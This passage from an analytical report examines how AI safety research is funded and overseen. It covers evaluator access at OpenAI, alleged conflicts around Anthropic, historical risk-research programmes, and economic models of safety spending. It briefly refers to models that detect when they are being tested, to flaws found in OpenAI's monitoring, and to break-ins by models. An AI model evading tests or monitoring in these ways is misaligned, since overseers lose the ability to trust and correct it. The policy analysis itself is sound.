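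OpenAI will share some of its source code, training data, monitoring records and unreleased models, depending on the task. Apollo must explain which questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may describe how the redactions affect its conclusions, which is an improvement on the summer review, when METR and Redwood could not disclose the redactions.

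Conversations with employees are more tightly restricted. Apollo can publish what it learns from them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Apollo must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who wants to report a problem quietly would therefore have good reason not to talk to Apollo.

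Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mowshowitz concluded that the terms fall well short of the access Altman had promised, though he was glad the work was happening at all. He pointed out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. An evaluator could approve of OpenAI's tests without learning whether managers acted on the results.

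Mother Jones also reported that OpenAI can in many cases approve the individual members of the assessors' teams. Goodfire raises a different concern, because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion before Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may well make training safer, but Mowshowitz thought it looked more like contract work than independent inspection.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Its rules also cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and disputes. Companies reasonably worry that evaluators who see their methods could later take them to a rival. A cooling-off period addresses this more directly than a ban on reading messages.

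Deep access also helps because tests predict real behaviour poorly, a problem Alex Mallen of Redwood raised with NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). With training records and reports of real incidents, evaluators can study what models did outside tests. They lose some of this advantage when their visits are short or their tasks are narrow.

### Do ties to Anthropic discourage criticism?

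On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, published *MisAnthropic*, a statement declaring that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*, CAIS accused Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to win trust while retreating from its commitments. The signatories included the Nobel laureate economist Oliver Hart and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of Anthropic's competitor xAI. CAIS also argues that ties to Anthropic discourage criticism of the company.

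Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, were both early investors in Anthropic. A young organisation that hopes for a grant from Anthropic's founders has an obvious reason to soften its criticism of the company. Researchers also move between non-profits and Anthropic, so a harsh critic may be risking a future job there.

Showing that these ties have silenced anyone is much harder, because there is no record of articles that people decided not to write. There are also counterexamples. METR questioned Anthropic's risk report while accepting free use of its models. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, accused it of "gambling with our lives". He has since pledged to donate his equity.

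Anthropic answered Coxon that it has "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and has always been open about the risks. In October, Amodei replied to another critic, Nathan Calvin, by listing decisions that he said showed the company's commitment, including delaying the Mythos model, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and contributing 5% in stock to a public benefit fund. Mowshowitz accepted that these steps had been costly, but thought other considerations had forced several of them. Costly decisions are evidence that Anthropic cares about safety, but they do not answer CAIS's point about its critics, and a large new charitable fund could even give more people a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

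Researchers could test the claim by comparing how groups with and without Anthropic ties reacted to the break-ins by the two companies' models. CAIS would have better evidence if the groups with ties criticised OpenAI much more harshly, after allowing for the greater scale of the Hugging Face attack. Funders could help by publishing their holdings in AI companies alongside their grants.

### Donations that rise and fall with AI shares

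Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. He puts that at four or five times the Gates Foundation's annual spending. His projection covers all causes and assumed that both Anthropic and OpenAI would list their shares. If 1% went to AI safety, that would add $400 million a year, about as much as Coefficient Giving's published grants for 2025.

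Anthropic's listing raised $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. It had been valued at $965 billion in June, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). A donor whose wealth was entirely in Anthropic shares could therefore have become about 55% richer on paper in five months.

The same donor could lose the money as quickly. Suppose a foundation holds $10 billion of AI shares and gives away 5% of their value, or $500 million, each year. If the shares lose 80% of their value, the loss that Chen asked grantmakers to consider, the annual budget falls to $100 million. An evaluator with a one-year grant might have to lay off most of its staff, and other donors with similar holdings would be cutting their grants at the same time.

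Outside safety research could be at least as urgent after a fall in share prices. The fall might slow the development of new models, but developers short of money could also cut their own safety teams or release products sooner. A serious accident might even cause the fall, and outside investigators would then lose funding just when governments most needed them.

The OpenAI Foundation has the most direct conflict of interest, because it owns a large stake in OpenAI. If it paid an evaluator who found a serious fault in an OpenAI model, the finding could lower the value of that stake and so reduce the foundation's budget. Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's co-founders, also runs the foundation's AI resilience programme.

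Donors can limit both problems by selling some of their AI shares early and investing the proceeds elsewhere, although a donor who sold in June would have missed the 55% rise. They can also commit money for several years at once, so that an evaluator does not have to ask for more in the month it publishes an unfavorable report.

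## Earlier programmes: risk research in genomics, nanotechnology and modified crops

Governments paid for research on the risks of new technologies long before large AI models existed. In the United States, the Human Genome Project reserved part of its budget for ethical and social questions, and the National Nanotechnology Initiative funded studies of whether very small particles harm people or the environment. The EU has supported research on the safety of genetically modified organisms since 1982. Enough time has passed to see what became of the results of all three programmes. In 2025, the sociologist Alondra Nelson proposed a programme for AI modelled on the genome one, with a central part for affected communities (Making Science Public, *Participation at the core*, 2025).

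### The Human Genome Project's reserved share

The Human Genome Project set out to read the complete sequence of human DNA, at an expected cost of about $3 billion over 15 years. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy ran the American part. In October 1988 James Watson, the first head of the NIH's part, announced that some of the money would go to studying the project's effects on society. This research became the programme on ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI).

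*Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) reports that the NIH initially set aside 3% of its genome budget for this research and raised the share to 5% in 1991. Congress made 5% the legal minimum for the NIH in 1993. The Department of Energy reserved 3% after Senator Al Gore pressed it to do so at a hearing in 1989, and never raised its share.

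The NIH's ELSI budget grew from $1.57 million in fiscal 1990 to $23.53 million in fiscal 2023, according to *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024), published by the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), which runs the programme for the NIH. The 2023 amount is only a little more than the Alignment Project had at its launch, but NHGRI must now set aside for ELSI at least 5% of what it spends on outside researchers each year.

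### Who chose the questions

A Working Group of outside experts set the early agenda. Nancy Wexler, a clinical psychologist, chaired it, and the other six members included specialists in genetics, law and ethics. The programme invited proposals on nine topics, ranging from fairness in insurance to the history of eugenics, and researchers designed their own projects within them. In 2020 about two thirds of the money still went to projects that researchers had devised themselves.

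Hanna (1995), a science policy consultant, considered the Working Group's priorities too narrow. The group concentrated on privacy, fairness and the safety and effectiveness of genetic tests, and neglected commercial influence on research and geneticists' own conflicts of interest. Organisations for disabled people and for people with genetic diseases repeatedly asked for representation, and the Working Group responded by inviting guests to its meetings.

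The genome centre's director could also dismiss the members. In 1996 Francis Collins, who had succeeded Watson as director, vetoed a planned book on behavioural genetics. Lori Andrews, who chaired the Working Group, resigned and accused the centre of interfering with the group's budget and public positions. Collins denied silencing anyone but said the group's autonomy had limits because it was not a free-standing commission. He and a Department of Energy official ordered an outside evaluation, and by 1997 the Working Group no longer existed.

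People disagree about whether Watson ever wanted strong critics. According to Andrews, he said he had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". *Grand Challenges in Global Health* quotes him as saying of the programme, "It kept us from being attacked". But Hanna found that people who had worked closely with him thought he sincerely believed in the research.

### Did ELSI lead to the 2008 law on genetic discrimination?

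The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 prohibits American health insurers and employers from discriminating based on genetic information. An insurer may not, for example, charge a healthy woman more because a test shows she has a high risk of breast cancer. Dolan and colleagues count the law among the concrete results of ELSI research.

The programme's connection with the first bill is well documented. In July 1995 the Working Group and a partnership on breast cancer held a workshop on genetic discrimination in health insurance, and *Science* published their recommendations that year. Slaughter, the congresswoman who introduced the first bill, also in 1995, recalls in *Genetic Information Non-Discrimination Act* (2013) that an article by Collins and others aroused her interest in the subject. Her footnote cites the *Science* article.

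In *The ELSI Research Program and Genetic Nondiscrimination Legislation*, DeWeese compared the recommendations with six bills from the Congress of 1999–2000. She looked for five provisions, such as a ban on refusing cover and a penalty for breaking the law. Three bills had all five, two had four, and one had two. She also surveyed people who might have been involved. Eleven of those who replied had worked on the bills or the recommendations, and seven of them said the bills included the recommendations.

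These matches are weaker evidence than they seem, because anyone writing a law against genetic discrimination in insurance would probably forbid insurers to refuse cover or raise premiums, with or without a workshop's advice. Wisconsin had already passed a law on the subject in 1991. Several people in the survey had also helped write the recommendations, so they had some reason to believe in their own influence.

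Slaughter's bill then took 13 years to become law, mostly for reasons that had little to do with research. A business coalition led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued that existing laws were sufficient and that employers would face frivolous lawsuits. The Senate passed the bill unanimously in 2003 and again in 2005, but Republican leaders in the House would not allow a vote, even though 242 of the 435 members co-sponsored the bill in 2003–04. The House passed it by 420 votes to 3 in April 2007, after the Democrats won control.

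ELSI therefore helped to start the bill and probably shaped its contents, but the change of control in the House explains much better why it passed when it did. The reserved share may also have contributed less than the Working Group, whose activities the two agencies paid for from their administrative budgets, on top of the money set aside for grants.

### Research with no route into policy

DeWeese summarises the main criticism of ELSI: it mostly supported academic research, its studies rarely ended with policy recommendations, and it had no clear way to get its results to policymakers. Thomas Murray, a member of the Working Group, had warned in 1992 that the group was neither a commission nor a regulator and that the public should not rely on it as if it were.

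The evaluators whom Collins helped to appoint largely agreed, concluding in NHGRI's *Report on the Joint NIH/DOE Committee* that a group attached to two research agencies was badly placed to make policy on health insurance or employment. They recommended a separate committee in the office of the health secretary, who set up one on genetic testing in 1998. That committee's successor later used ELSI research in a report that became part of the evidence in the Supreme Court case against Myriad Genetics, which held patents on human genes.

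Findings were easier to put into practice where the NIH itself made the rules. Dolan and colleagues credit ELSI research with better consent forms for genetic studies and with NIH policies on sharing genetic data, neither of which needed an act of Congress. According to NHGRI, a model privacy law that the Department of Energy had funded also directly affected state legislation.

Dolan and colleagues do not think every ELSI programme should have to prove a direct effect on policy. A study of how patients understand their test results can be useful without changing any law. But they want funders to make clear who is responsible for turning findings into policy. If academics are to do it, funders should train and support them.

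### Nanotechnology

Nanotechnology uses materials with structures about 1 to 100 nanometres across, at most about a thousandth of the width of a human hair. Some substances behave differently at this size, so tests on larger pieces do not show whether tiny particles are safe to breathe in or release into rivers. President Clinton launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative in his budget for fiscal 2001. Congress provided about $20.9 billion for it through fiscal 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2015).

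Safety research received a small part of US federal nanotechnology funding. The National Nanotechnology Initiative's *NNI Budget*, from around 2012, lists almost $18 billion in total funding since fiscal 2001 and nearly $650 million for environmental, health and safety research since 2005, or about 3.6% of the total. The share since 2005 was probably a little over 4%, because the $18 billion includes four earlier years.

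The two agencies most directly concerned with harm to people and the environment received even less. In 2001 the Environmental Protection Agency had $5 million of the initiative's $464 million, or 1.1%, and the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, which studies dangers at work, had nothing. By the 2009 budget the initiative had more than tripled in size, but the two agencies' combined share was still only 1.4%, or $21 million of $1,527 million. Other agencies also paid for safety research, so these figures do not show the full amount spent on it.

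The 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003 required the National Nanotechnology Initiative to study ethical, legal and environmental concerns and to involve the public in discussing them. It also required an annual report, and a review every three years by the National Research Council, which advises the government on science. The Act did not reserve a share of the budget for safety. It authorised agency spending only until the end of fiscal 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2013). The House voted 407 to 6 in 2008 to renew and amend the Act, but the Senate did not act on its own version.

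In December 2008 the National Research Council strongly criticised the government's strategy for nanotechnology safety research, finding no clear goals, no plan for reaching them and no way of measuring progress. It also found that agencies had counted studies with other main purposes, such as developing medical treatments, as risk research, so the government had spent less on risk research than it reported. If a fixed share of AI companies' spending were set aside for safety, the same relabelling problem would arise, and the companies would have more reason than the agencies to exaggerate.

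In 2012 another council committee found that nobody had enough authority over the agencies' budgets to carry out a safety strategy. It also wanted a clearer separation between the people responsible for promoting nanotechnology and those responsible for studying its risks. A coordinating office can ask an agency to fill a gap in the research, but the agency may prefer to spend the money on its own mission.

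### EU research on modified crops

The EU paid groups of laboratories in different countries to work together on the safety of genetically modified organisms. CORDIS's *Commission presents GMO research projects* describes the first round in the table, and the European Commission's *A decade of EU-funded GMO research* (2010) describes the second.

| Period | Projects | Research groups | EU funding |
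|---|---|---|---|
| 1985–2000 | 81 | Over 400 | About €70 million |
| 2001–2010 | 50 | Over 400 | About €200 million |

The Commission puts its total funding since 1982 at more than €300 million, some of which went to purposes other than risk research. Of the 50 projects in the second round, 21 came under environmental effects, 10 under food safety and 10 under managing and communicating risk. The other nine concerned plants used to make fuel, medicines and industrial materials, and included work on improving poplar trees as an energy source.

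Other projects were directly about safety. One examined whether genes from modified food could pass into bacteria in the human gut. Another looked for ways to keep insects from becoming resistant to the insecticide that some modified crops produce.

In 2010 the Commission concluded that genetically modified organisms were "not per se more risky" than the products of conventional plant breeding. Its first review, in October 2001, had found no new risks to health or the environment and suggested that precise methods and closer regulation probably made modified crops even safer than conventional ones, according to FoodNavigator's *Biotech foods safe, EU report declares* (2001).

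Neither review settled how the EU should regulate these crops. The Commission's conclusion was about genetic modification as a method, but a particular crop can still be dangerous because of the gene added to it. If the gene produces a protein that causes allergies, the crop may harm people even though the method is no riskier than ordinary breeding. Regulators therefore had to assess each crop separately.

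Many people also objected to modified crops for reasons that feeding experiments could not address, because they had nothing to do with toxicity. An organic farmer may fear that pollen from a neighbour's field will make his harvest unsaleable, and a voter may dislike the power of large seed companies.

Governments also made the final decisions on modified crops. The European Food Safety Authority gives a scientific opinion on each crop, but member states vote on whether to approve it, and several voted against approval regardless of the opinion. When the first review came out, the EU had approved no new modified crops for about three years, and it did not resume approvals until 2004. The Commission later suggested that countries should be able to restrict cultivation on social, economic or ethical grounds, even without a scientifically established risk. A 2015 law gave them that right.

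The Commission's conclusions were easier to dismiss because it paid for the projects, wrote the summary and, in the same book, promoted biotechnology as a source of growth and jobs. Outside laboratories did the research, so the findings may well be sound, but someone who distrusted the Commission had little reason to accept its account of them.

The research was more useful for carrying out policy than for choosing it. It produced ways to detect modified ingredients in food and animal feed, and to grow modified and conventional crops in the same region. Regulators need such methods to enforce a labelling rule, whether or not they think the crops are dangerous.

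### The three programmes compared

The programmes differed in how well their budgets were protected, how independent they were, when they began and how their findings could reach decision-makers.

| | Genome ELSI programme | Nanotechnology safety research | EU research on modified crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected budget | At least 5% of the NIH genome budget, by law from 1993 | No fixed share | No fixed share, but grants from multi-year EU research programmes |
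| Independence | Outside researchers, with priorities set inside the genome programme | Agencies that also promoted the technology chose the research | Outside researchers, but the Commission wrote the overall conclusions |
| Timing | Began with the Human Genome Project | Published safety total starts four years after the initiative | Began over a decade before modified foods reached European shops |
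| Formal link to decisions | None at first; a committee under the health secretary from 1998 | Reports and outside reviews, with no control over agencies' budgets | Findings could inform risk assessments, but governments voted on approvals |

A protected budget kept the ELSI programme going for more than three decades, through changes of director and the completion of the Human Genome Project. It did not make the programme independent, because Collins could veto a book while the institute still spent its full 5%. Some critics also thought 5% was far too little. Troy Duster, the sociologist who temporarily replaced Andrews, suggested dividing the budget equally between genome science and its social consequences.

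An early start gave lawmakers time to act before a harmful practice became common. Only about 300 genetic tests existed when Slaughter introduced her bill in 1995, and most were for rare diseases or research. Opponents argued that the law was premature because genetic discrimination was still fairly rare. Modified crops also faced a long political dispute, despite early research.

All three programmes were weakest in linking research to decisions. No minister, regulator or congressional committee had to respond to a finding by a set date. This may not have been the only reason for slow progress, because the programmes also differed in their politics and in the kind of harm they studied. But the genetic discrimination bill shows that even a proposal with majority support can wait for years if nobody has to bring it to a vote.

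### How large models differ

The Human Genome Project was largely a public project, so Congress could attach a condition to money it was already providing. Private developers dominate the market for large models. If a government reserved 5% of its own AI research budget for safety, universities would benefit, but the developers could keep spending as before. Reserving a share of private spending would require the developers' agreement or a new law.

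AI developers also control much of what researchers need to study. The Human Genome Project published its DNA sequences, so an ELSI researcher did not need a company's permission to examine them. Someone who wants to study an unreleased model or its training records usually needs the developer's permission. A grant can pay a researcher's salary without giving her access to the model, so a funder may have to negotiate access before awarding the money.

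Large models also change much faster than crops. A variety of maize stays much the same from one season to the next, so a four-year study can still describe the crop on sale when the results come out. Anthropic revealed Mythos in spring 2026 and had moved on to Mythos 5.1 by September. By the time a four-year study of a single model was finished, probably nobody would still be using that model.

Funders can partly solve this by paying for methods that work on more than one model, such as methods for telling whether a model detects that it is being tested or for overseeing large groups of agents. They can also keep funding experienced teams between incidents, as Coefficient Giving did with its grant to Redwood Research.

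Faster research will help less if legislators still take 13 years to act on it. They could agree in advance who has to respond to a serious finding and how quickly, as the EU has done for alerts from its scientific panel on AI.

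## What economic models say about paying for safety research

Congress required the genome programme to spend at least 5% of its budget on ethical and social research. Economists can use models to calculate such a figure for AI from the size of the danger and the effect of the spending. They can also use models to study whether developers will respond to safer methods by moving faster, and which other work should get less computing power so that safety can have more. Setting a percentage doesn't settle either question.

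### How much a society should spend

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the value of about $10 million that American agencies put on a life when they set safety policy. At that value, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's annual output per person of about $85,000. Jones also points to Covid-19, which killed about 0.3% of the people it threatened, and to which the United States responded by giving up nearly 4% of its GDP.

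His model has one typical person, who divides income between consumption and reducing the risk from AI. A single chance of extinction comes at the end of a period of about ten years. The person keeps adding to safety spending until another dollar would do more good as consumption. At that point:

safety spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption. An average American consumes $56,000 a year, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the formula gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

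In the full model, each extra dollar of safety spending removes less risk than the one before. Jones assumes that money can remove at most half of the 1% risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk. He ignores future generations. The table shows his answer and how it changes when he varies one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Best spending, share of GDP each year |
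|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones then ran 10 million trials with randomly chosen values. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, and in about two thirds of the trials it was at least 1%, which for the United States is roughly $290 billion a year. In a third of the trials, the optimal amount was zero, because the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it.

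The percentages look too high by the paper's own figures, at least in the March 2025 version. Giving up 15.8% of $56,000 every year for ten years costs each person about $88,000. In the model this lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The calculation seems to count ten years of spending as one. Correcting for this cuts the rough estimate from 1.8% to about 0.2%, and optimal spending in the full model falls to zero under Jones's starting assumptions.

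The argument can still justify spending after the correction, because many researchers think the risk is well above 1%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. With his other assumptions unchanged, the corrected formula supports some spending once the risk passes about 2.4%, and about 8% of GDP a year at a risk of 5%. The case for very large budgets therefore depends on a fairly high estimate of the risk.

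Effectiveness matters just as much, but Jones had no data to estimate it, and he told Gilson (2026) that he could not say exactly what the right number was. His model also leaves out how fast a field can grow. In PierreChuzeville's scenario, safety research could responsibly use $0.92 billion in 2028, and one per cent of American GDP is about 300 times that amount.

### When safer methods lead to faster development

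Jones models a typical person without rivals, which leaves out the competition between AI developers. Robert Trager, Allan Dafoe and three co-authors built a model in which competing developers choose how capable a system to release. A more capable system is more likely to win the market but also more likely to cause a disaster. When research makes every system safer, a developer can either keep its plans and face a lower risk, or use the extra safety to release a more capable system.

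The second response is risk compensation, taking more risk because a safety measure has made each step less dangerous. A driver who goes a little faster because he is wearing a seat belt does the same. In its simplest form:

total danger = danger per unit of speed × speed

Suppose developers face a 10% risk of disaster, the risk is proportional to the speed of development, and research halves the risk at any given speed. If they continue at the same speed, the risk falls to 5%. At 1.5 times the speed it is 7.5%, so half of the benefit is lost. At twice the speed the risk is back to 10%, and at 2.2 times it is 11%, higher than it was without the research.

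How much developers speed up when safety methods improve depends on how careful they were to begin with. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* explains that a reckless developer may already be close to the highest performance it can achieve. It has little room to speed up, so better safety methods reduce risk almost as much as they would if it didn't speed up at all. A moderately careful developer has been holding back, so it can speed up when safety methods improve. Small safety advances may then leave total risk unchanged, and only a large one lowers it.

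Total risk can rise in the model, but only under restrictive assumptions, and Modeling Cooperation calls that result "highly unlikely to apply in practice". A partial loss of the benefit is much more plausible, and it would reduce the effectiveness in Jones's formula. For example, a method that halves the danger in a laboratory test would reduce it by only 25% in practice if developers responded by going 1.5 times as fast.

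In a preliminary draft, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) studied a similar race between two states. Each can use its most powerful technology, use a weaker and better understood version, or wait and learn more. In one example with fairly low hostility, both states always use their most powerful version when each attempt carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster. Above about 20%, neither does so while one state is ahead, and both use only the weaker version if the trailing state catches up. Research that cut the risk of an attempt from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. If research cut the risk to 1%, both states would still use their most powerful version, but with very little danger. Greater hostility makes the race more dangerous, but it also makes safety research more likely to help, because bitter rivals are already taking most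 of the risks they can.

Developers may also cut their own safety work when outsiders do more of it. *Notes on risk compensation*, a forum post from 2024, calls this crowding out and treats it as a separate problem from risk compensation. A funder could detect crowding out by tracking a developer's safety staff and computing power. Tracking these would not reveal risk compensation, because a company could keep its whole safety team and still release more dangerous models.

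The post suggested that compensation was probably weak at the time, since safety concerns were hardly holding developers back. This may have changed. As Gan notes, Anthropic states in its prospectus that it has delayed releases and limited early access to some models so that safety measures could keep pace. If safety concerns delay a release, a better safeguard will bring it forward.

Evaluations probably cause less of this problem than safeguards do. A test that uncovers an unexpected danger gives a developer a reason to slow down, although a reassuring result could encourage it to speed up. Funders can also pair research with rules. If a regulator capped total risk or the pace of development, developers could not cancel out the whole benefit of the research by moving faster.

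*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) examines public support for computing power, using a model in which developers buy it and divide it between safety and performance. In the model, making computing power cheaper for everyone improves safety only if safety benefits more from extra computing than performance does. Lowering the price for one developer can also improve safety if the discount discourages its rivals from a risky attempt to keep up, or if that developer is much more careful than the others.

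All these results depend on simple rules for how developers respond. *Information in risky technology races*, a related study, warns against relying too heavily on any single model, including its own.

### Whether customers or capability research should give up computing power

Gan asks whether a developer that wants more computing power for safety should take it from customers or from capability research. In his 18-month scenario, which ends when AI outperforms top human experts, capability research starts with 50% of the power, safety with 5% and customers with 45%. The danger he has in mind is that people permanently lose control of AI. In words, his main equation is:

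danger in a month = (danger from the current model + danger from new advances) × share of danger that safety knowledge has not removed

The current AI model poses a risk every month it is in use, and each advance adds some risk however slowly it comes. Safety knowledge reduces both risks. In the starting scenario, half of the learning about safety requires no computing power set aside for it and comes, for example, from watching models in use. The other half depends on computing power with diminishing returns, so doubling safety's share of computing power from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

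Gan caps customers' losses at about two months' worth of service. Taking computing power only from customers at a constant rate raises the safety share to 14.8% and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Doing most of the safety work early lowers that chance to 51%, partly because customers lose less while the models are still relatively weak.

Taking a percentage point from capability research instead would delay the end of the scenario by 0.11 months, or about three days. It would also remove about 25% more danger than taking the point from customers, because safety knowledge would have more time to build up before each more capable model arrived. But customers would wait longer for better models and for the computing power that capability research no longer needs once the scenario ends.

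Which source is cheaper depends on that last cost. The table uses Gan's scale to show how much danger each source removes per unit of service that customers lose.

| When capability research ends | Power taken from customers | Power taken from capability research | Cheaper source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers can use all the freed computing power | 0.084 | 0.062 | Customers |
| Customers can use none of it | 0.084 | 0.111 | Capability research |

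The break-even point comes when customers can use 63.5% of all computing power after the scenario ends. A company whose training chips are poorly suited to answering customers' questions might fall below that share, and should then slow its capability research too.

The answer changes if capability research starts with a larger share of computing power. Above 64%, taking power for safety from capability research sacrifices less than taking it from customers, regardless of what customers can use later, because losing one percentage point slows capability research so little. In the first half of 2026, at least 73% of Anthropic's spending on computing went to uses other than paying customers. Gan concludes that such a company should take the power for safety from capability research. But the 73% includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be below 64%.

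The case for taking more from capability research also grows with the size of the sacrifice, because as customers lose computing power, what remains becomes more valuable to them. Once the permitted loss of service passes about 30% of what customers would have received during the 18 months, taking any further computing power from capability research loses less value than taking it from customers, even if customers could later use all the freed power.

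These results are only as reliable as the scenario behind them. Gan set the productivity of safety research by assuming that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, a judgement he adapted from the AI Futures Project. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as he assumed, slowing capability research would increase the danger, because the extra months of exposure would outweigh the extra knowledge.

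The starting scenario also assumes that the danger ends once AI outperforms top experts. When Gan let the danger continue past that point, one rule with constant shares and the same limit on lost services left a 99% chance of catastrophe. The change hardly affected which source was cheaper, but neither source made the developer safe.

The model represents rivals only as a 12-month limit on delay. In reality, a competitor might speed up if it saw a careful developer slow down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which having more firms in an industry moves resources from safety towards speed. A rule that applied to only one company could therefore achieve less than Gan's figures suggest. Applying it to every company would avoid much of this problem.

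### Compulsory insurance as a source of research money

Trout proposes compulsory catastrophe insurance for AI developers, provided by an insurer they own jointly. The insurer could pay for research that no developer would fund alone, because it would benefit from every accident the research prevented.

Suppose each of five developers has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $20 billion of insured damage. Each developer's expected cost is $20 million a year. A $30 million study would produce a method that halves the chance for all five but is useful for only a year. Each developer would save $10 million, so none would pay for the study. An insurer that covered all five would save $50 million, so it would have good reason to pay.

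Insurance can also make people less careful because someone else pays for the damage, which economists call moral hazard. It differs from risk compensation, in which people take more risks because an activity has become safer. Trout expects insurance to reduce harm only when the insurer does enough to outweigh moral hazard. The insurer can leave part of each loss with the developer, inspect the developer's work, charge more for dangerous conduct or refuse cover. A premium that rose whenever a developer took more risk would also discourage risk compensation, which a research grant cannot do.

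Competing insurers have sometimes charged too little to win customers, or encouraged clients to meet requirements only on paper and hide information, so Trout wants one specialised insurer to cover the few main developers. He would also bar a developer from using an insurer that it alone owns, because that insurer would gain nothing from making other companies safer.

It is hard to set an insurance premium for an event that has never happened. If the yearly chance of a $20 billion loss could be anywhere from one in 10,000 to one in 100, the expected yearly cost ranges from $2 million to $200 million. A premium that is too low would raise little for research and reward careless developers, while one that is too high could drive out smaller companies.

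An insurer also has no financial reason to prevent damage it would not have to pay for. If its policy pays at most $20 billion, it saves the same amount by preventing a $20 billion disaster as by preventing a $1 trillion one. It would never pay a claim for human extinction, the risk that Jones considers. Insurance could support research on large accidents that a society would survive, but research on the worst cases would still need public or charitable money.

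### Quantities that nobody has measured well

Jones and Gan had little evidence for figures they needed, so they estimated them by judgement and tested how much the answers changed when those estimates varied. The table lists the most important gaps in the evidence.

| Quantity | What the models assume | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe | Jones: 1% over about ten years. Gan: 75% in his scenario, with 25% as a lower case | Largely decides how much is worth spending |
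| Danger that safety work removes | Jones: a year's GDP removes half of the removable risk. Gan: a 12-month pause cuts 75% to 40% | If it is low enough, spending is not worthwhile |
| How much developers speed up when methods become safer | A response that follows from assumed costs and rewards | Decides how much of the benefit remains |
| How much extra computing speeds up capability research | Gan: the pace follows the square root of computing power | Decides how long a cut in research delays progress |
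| What customers lose when they get less service | Gan: the value of service follows its square root | Can reverse the choice between customers and research |

Jones's figure is the chance of extinction, while Gan's is the chance of catastrophe if AI has already automated coding and developers then go at full speed, so the two are estimates of different things.

Some of the other gaps would be fairly easy to narrow. Developers could compare the results of research projects that received different amounts of computing power. Records of customer demand and idle chips would show how much extra computing power customers could actually use. Gan asks for both kinds of data, but the companies hold most of it.

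Risk compensation is harder to measure. A researcher could check whether developers shorten their testing or release more powerful models after a new safety method appears. But the method might have appeared because a more powerful model was already on the way, so the timing alone wouldn't show that the method led to the release. Comparing developers that adopted the method at different times would help, but there are only a few of them and they watch one another closely.

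The hardest thing to measure is how much danger safety work removes, because the catastrophe it is meant to prevent has never happened. Gan wants to measure safety knowledge by how far it lowers the assessed danger, rather than by the number of papers or tests. Several groups of experts could estimate the danger of the same model before and after a new safeguard is added, without seeing one another's answers. Their estimates would still be judgements, but if the groups disagreed widely, a funder would know not to put much trust in any single figure for effectiveness.

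## What has been measured about the effects of research funding

Jones and Gan both had to guess how much danger safety research removes. Economists have measured the effects of grants in older fields such as medicine and energy, usually by counting papers, patents or investment. For large models, researchers have counted papers and run some careful experiments on particular methods, but there is hardly any evidence on whether the funding has prevented harm.

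### Four outcomes

Suppose a grant pays researchers to develop a method for making a model flag uncertain answers. They may publish several papers on a method that fails outside their laboratory. If the method works, a developer may still not use it, because customers prefer confident answers. A developer that does use it may then sell the model for riskier tasks, a form of risk compensation.

| Outcome | Possible measure | Evidence for AI safety |
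|---|---|---|
| More researchers and papers | Headcounts and publications | Good counts of papers, but little on what would have happened without the grants |
| Better methods | Tests of the same model with and without the method | Experiments on particular methods |
| Adoption by developers | Changes to training, monitoring or release | A few cases, such as the flaws OpenAI fixed after METR and Redwood tested its monitoring |
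| Less harm | Accidents, crimes and deaths | No reliable measure for rare disasters |

Even when developers have clearly adopted a method, funders may not deserve the credit. Training models on people's preferences between answers was once mainly a safety topic and is now standard in building commercial chatbots. It also makes chatbots more useful, so it might have spread without safety funding. The public also rarely learns what developers changed after an AISI test.

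### Grants for medical research

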